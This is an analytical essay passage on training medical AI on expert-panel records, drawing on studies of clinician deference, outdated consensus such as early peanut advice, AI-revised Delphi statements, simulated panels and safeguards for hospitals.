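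Other evidence on stated certainty is limited. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found two studies of it. In one, showing the AI's certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall but worsened them when the stated certainty was high. The review also describes a study in which people agreed with an AI more often when it told them what to do than when it neutrally described the situation. Panel recommendations are usually instructions, so a model trained on them would learn to give instructions too.

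Explanations improved accuracy in some experiments. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning step by step were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, gave no clear benefit. Part of the difference may come from the accuracy of the advice, because the step-by-step version was right in 16 of the 20 cases and the first diagnosis on the list was right in only 13.

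Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study of skin disease in which primary care doctors noticed the AI's mistakes and did best with no explanation, while people without medical training deferred to the AI. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, explanations from a language model raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong.

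These results conflict, and the studies differ in too many ways to say exactly why. Perhaps people can catch a bad argument if they know enough to form their own view first. That would be discouraging for tumor boards, which exist because no single doctor knows every field. A surgeon may judge a simulated radiation oncologist's argument more as a layperson would than as an expert would.

Agreement with a model can mislead doctors. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German trainee in general practice described "a false sense of security" when the AI had the same idea. If both the trainee and the model learned from the same panel's guidance, the model's agreement adds almost no evidence that the trainee is right.

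### When the consensus changes

Expert advice can turn out to be the opposite of what patients need. In 2000, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised that children at high risk of allergies should not eat peanuts until they were three. It dropped the advice in 2008 for lack of evidence. In the LEAP trial, published in 2015, most of the high-risk infants had no reaction to peanut in a skin test at the start. Among those infants, 13.7% of the ones who avoided peanuts were allergic at age five, compared with 1.9% of the ones who ate them regularly. In 2017, an American expert panel recommended giving peanut to the infants at highest risk from as early as four to six months, usually after an allergy test.

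A model trained on deliberation records from 2000 would have learned the old advice along with the reasons that made it persuasive, and would repeat both until somebody retrained it. Doctors might not correct it, even if they had new evidence. In the experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions, although the task was much simpler than real practice because they only chose whether to give a treatment.

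Looking up current sources helps most when the question is newer than the model. On older exam questions, CORA's searches raised accuracy by 0.3 percentage points for GPT-5 and 8.6 for the weaker Gemma 3. On questions about cases published after the models' training, the gains were 3.4 and 22.7 points. The newer questions also required written answers instead of multiple choice, which may account for some of the difference. In Mainz, the models had to follow German guidelines from memory because the prompt didn't include the text. Buhr and colleagues suggest that supplying the guidelines could reduce outdated advice.

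To keep a trained model current, developers would first need to label each record with the date the panel decided and the date of the newest evidence it considered. A panel that met in 2015 may have relied on a literature search from 2013. Each record would also need to list the evidence behind each recommendation, so that developers can find every affected record when a new trial overturns that evidence. For example, the LEAP trial contradicted earlier advice to delay giving infants peanuts, but a search for "peanut" would miss a record that advised delaying eggs for the same reason.

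The developers could then proceed as follows:

1. Mark the affected records as superseded, link them to the new evidence and stop supplying them to the model as current advice.
2. Show a warning, or block answers on the topic, until a corrected model is ready.
3. Retrain from a copy of the model that never saw the old records, using the corrected set. Further training of the current model might only cover up the old advice, which could return when someone words the question differently.
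4. Test the new model with many versions of the question, including ones that mention the old reasons.
5. Use the saved model version for each past answer to find patients who received the outdated advice.

Developers can keep a superseded record in the training data with its date and an account of why the advice changed, which could teach a model how experts respond to new evidence. Developers should remove the record entirely if an expert withdraws permission or the evidence turns out to be fraudulent. Even then, the tests in step 4 are necessary, because the model's original training data may have included old articles with the same advice.

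### When models help write the records

Language models now draft and revise statements for expert panels, and sometimes replace the experts. Gemini's role in the hybrid Delphi study is one example. If developers train new models on the resulting records, those models will learn partly from earlier models, and experts may appear to agree more and more even though no one has learned anything new.

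Nello, Tedone and colleagues (2026) tested the revision step in *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements*. They randomly divided 50 panelists into two groups, which voted on the same 28 statements about RNA-based medicines. For statements with less than 75% agreement, people wrote the revisions for one group and an AI system wrote them for the other. Two researchers checked the AI's revisions before the panelists voted again.

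| | Human revision | AI revision |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in the first round | 20 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Passed after revision | 26 of 28 (92.9%) | 24 of 28 (85.7%) |
| Share of failed statements that then passed | 6 of 8 | 11 of 15 |

The AI's success rate was about the same as the human revisers', but the panelists in the AI group were more critical in the first round. The AI therefore had more statements to revise, including some that the other group had already accepted. Those may have been easier to fix.

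The extra agreement is hard to interpret. A clearer statement can reveal agreement that bad wording had hidden, and the AI's revisions also cited evidence that panelists might not have known. But the system worked from a fixed library, and panelists' comments added only one reference to it. One statement passed with exactly 75% agreement (12 of 16 votes), though the group had 25 members. In three cases, the reviewer deleted a sentence beginning with "However" from the AI's text as unnecessary. If those sentences contained conditions, the revised statements lost the conditions that make such records worth training on.

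Agreement among simulated experts is even weaker evidence. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* used repeated answers from one model in place of a panel, and warns that the models' high agreement reflects internal consistency and doesn't make their answers more valid.

In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) measured how often a model's unanimous answers are wrong. They had a small model, Qwen3-8B, answer each medical exam question eight times. If the answers differed, the system searched for evidence and tried again. On one set of questions, all eight answers agreed on the first try in 746 cases, and 100 of those (13.4%) were wrong. On a much harder set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Larger models would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but eight answers from any one model come from the same training and may reflect the same misconception.

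When the copies took until the fourth round to agree, their answer was wrong 58% of the time, probably because those questions were harder. Wang and colleagues also challenged the unanimous answers with opposing evidence. Across three sets of questions, the majority abandoned 14 to 27% of the wrong answers but only 3 to 6% of the right ones. The challenge therefore helps identify mistakes, although the majority kept most of the wrong answers.

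Agreement could grow if developers repeatedly train models on the majority verdicts of simulated panels. Suppose 60% of specialists favor a treatment, and a model learns to recommend it 60% of the time. Developers use the model to simulate many panels of five independent members and save only each panel's majority verdict. About 68% of the panels will favor the treatment. A second model trained on those verdicts will recommend it 68% of the time, and 81% of its panels will favor it. In the third round, 95% of the panels will favor it. Saving every vote instead of the majority verdict would keep the average at 60%. Real panels would not follow these numbers exactly, and the loop is so far a prediction.

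The best reply to these worries is that simulated panels are quick to run and developers can check them against known answers. According to Lorenz and Fritz's *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a three-round human Delphi study typically takes three to four months. They gave copies of one model different professional backgrounds, such as malware analyst or compliance officer, and asked them to estimate how often various AI agents succeed at computer security tasks. Other researchers had already measured the success rates. For the two leading models tested, the correlation between the estimates and the real rates was 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for a guess based on the average of the other results.

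Simulated panels are also easy to reconvene. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated an older expert study of melting ice sheets and added measurements published since, one model's central estimates of sea-level rise fell by 11 to 28%. In another study, simulated experts disagreed with human experts about ransom payments. The simulated experts' written reasons showed that most of them had misread an ambiguous question, and rewording it removed most of the disagreement.

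This is a good argument for using simulated panels to estimate quantities, but a weaker one for using them as training data. The check against known answers covered only one round of estimates, so it doesn't show that the simulated discussion improved anything. Value judgments can't be checked this way because they have no known answers. The members' stated ranges contained the true value only 39 to 80% of the time. In one of the repeated studies, discussion reduced the differences between members running on the same model from 2.4 percentage points to 0.5, while the gap between different models hardly changed (4.8 to 4.4). A record of the final round would therefore make the panel's estimates look much more certain than they should. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and the disagreement between models.

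### Conditions for use

A hospital that uses such a model should name one person who is responsible for each decision, but this alone may not improve the decisions. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) had 96 doctors diagnose ten written cases with advice from GPT-5.2, under randomly assigned rules about responsibility. Doctors told they were fully responsible were right 60% of the time, the same as doctors told nothing. When the rules split responsibility equally between the doctor and the AI's developers, the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy much less well. Reminding doctors of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI raised accuracy to 72%.

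That reminder appears only when the doctor and the model disagree, so it can't catch a mistake they share. It helps if the responsible person writes down a decision before seeing the model's, as the board in Mainz did. In the skin disease study, people deferred to the AI more when they saw its explanation before making their own diagnosis.

The model's answer should begin by stating plainly that no panel has discussed this patient. It should present the strongest objection as prominently as the recommendation. If the answer draws on a real panel's record, the doctor should see how the votes split, what the dissenters wrote and how that panel's patients differed from this one. Wang and colleagues propose passing the record of dissent to a clinician whenever their system declines to answer, but they haven't tested whether clinicians find it useful.

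Every new deliberation record should state what models contributed to it. For each statement, the record should show who or what drafted it, which model version revised it, the text before and after revision, and whether the experts saw a model's answer before they voted. Developers can then leave out text written by models, or compare a model trained with it to one trained without it. Nello and colleagues had good reason not to tell panelists which group they were in, since knowing could have affected their votes, but anyone who later trains on the record needs that information. Simulated votes should never count toward the share of experts who support a statement.

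Finally, the hospital should monitor patient outcomes, because a mistake shared by the doctor, the panel and the model can show up only there. For each case, it should save the doctor's first decision, the model's advice, the final decision and the result. The hospital can then count how many decisions the model improved and how many it made worse, as Chanda and colleagues did with exam questions. Reviewers should include a random sample of cases in which everyone agreed, since nobody would otherwise look at them again. To find out whether the model helps overall, a group of hospitals could introduce it at different times, in random order, and compare patients treated with and without it over the same months.
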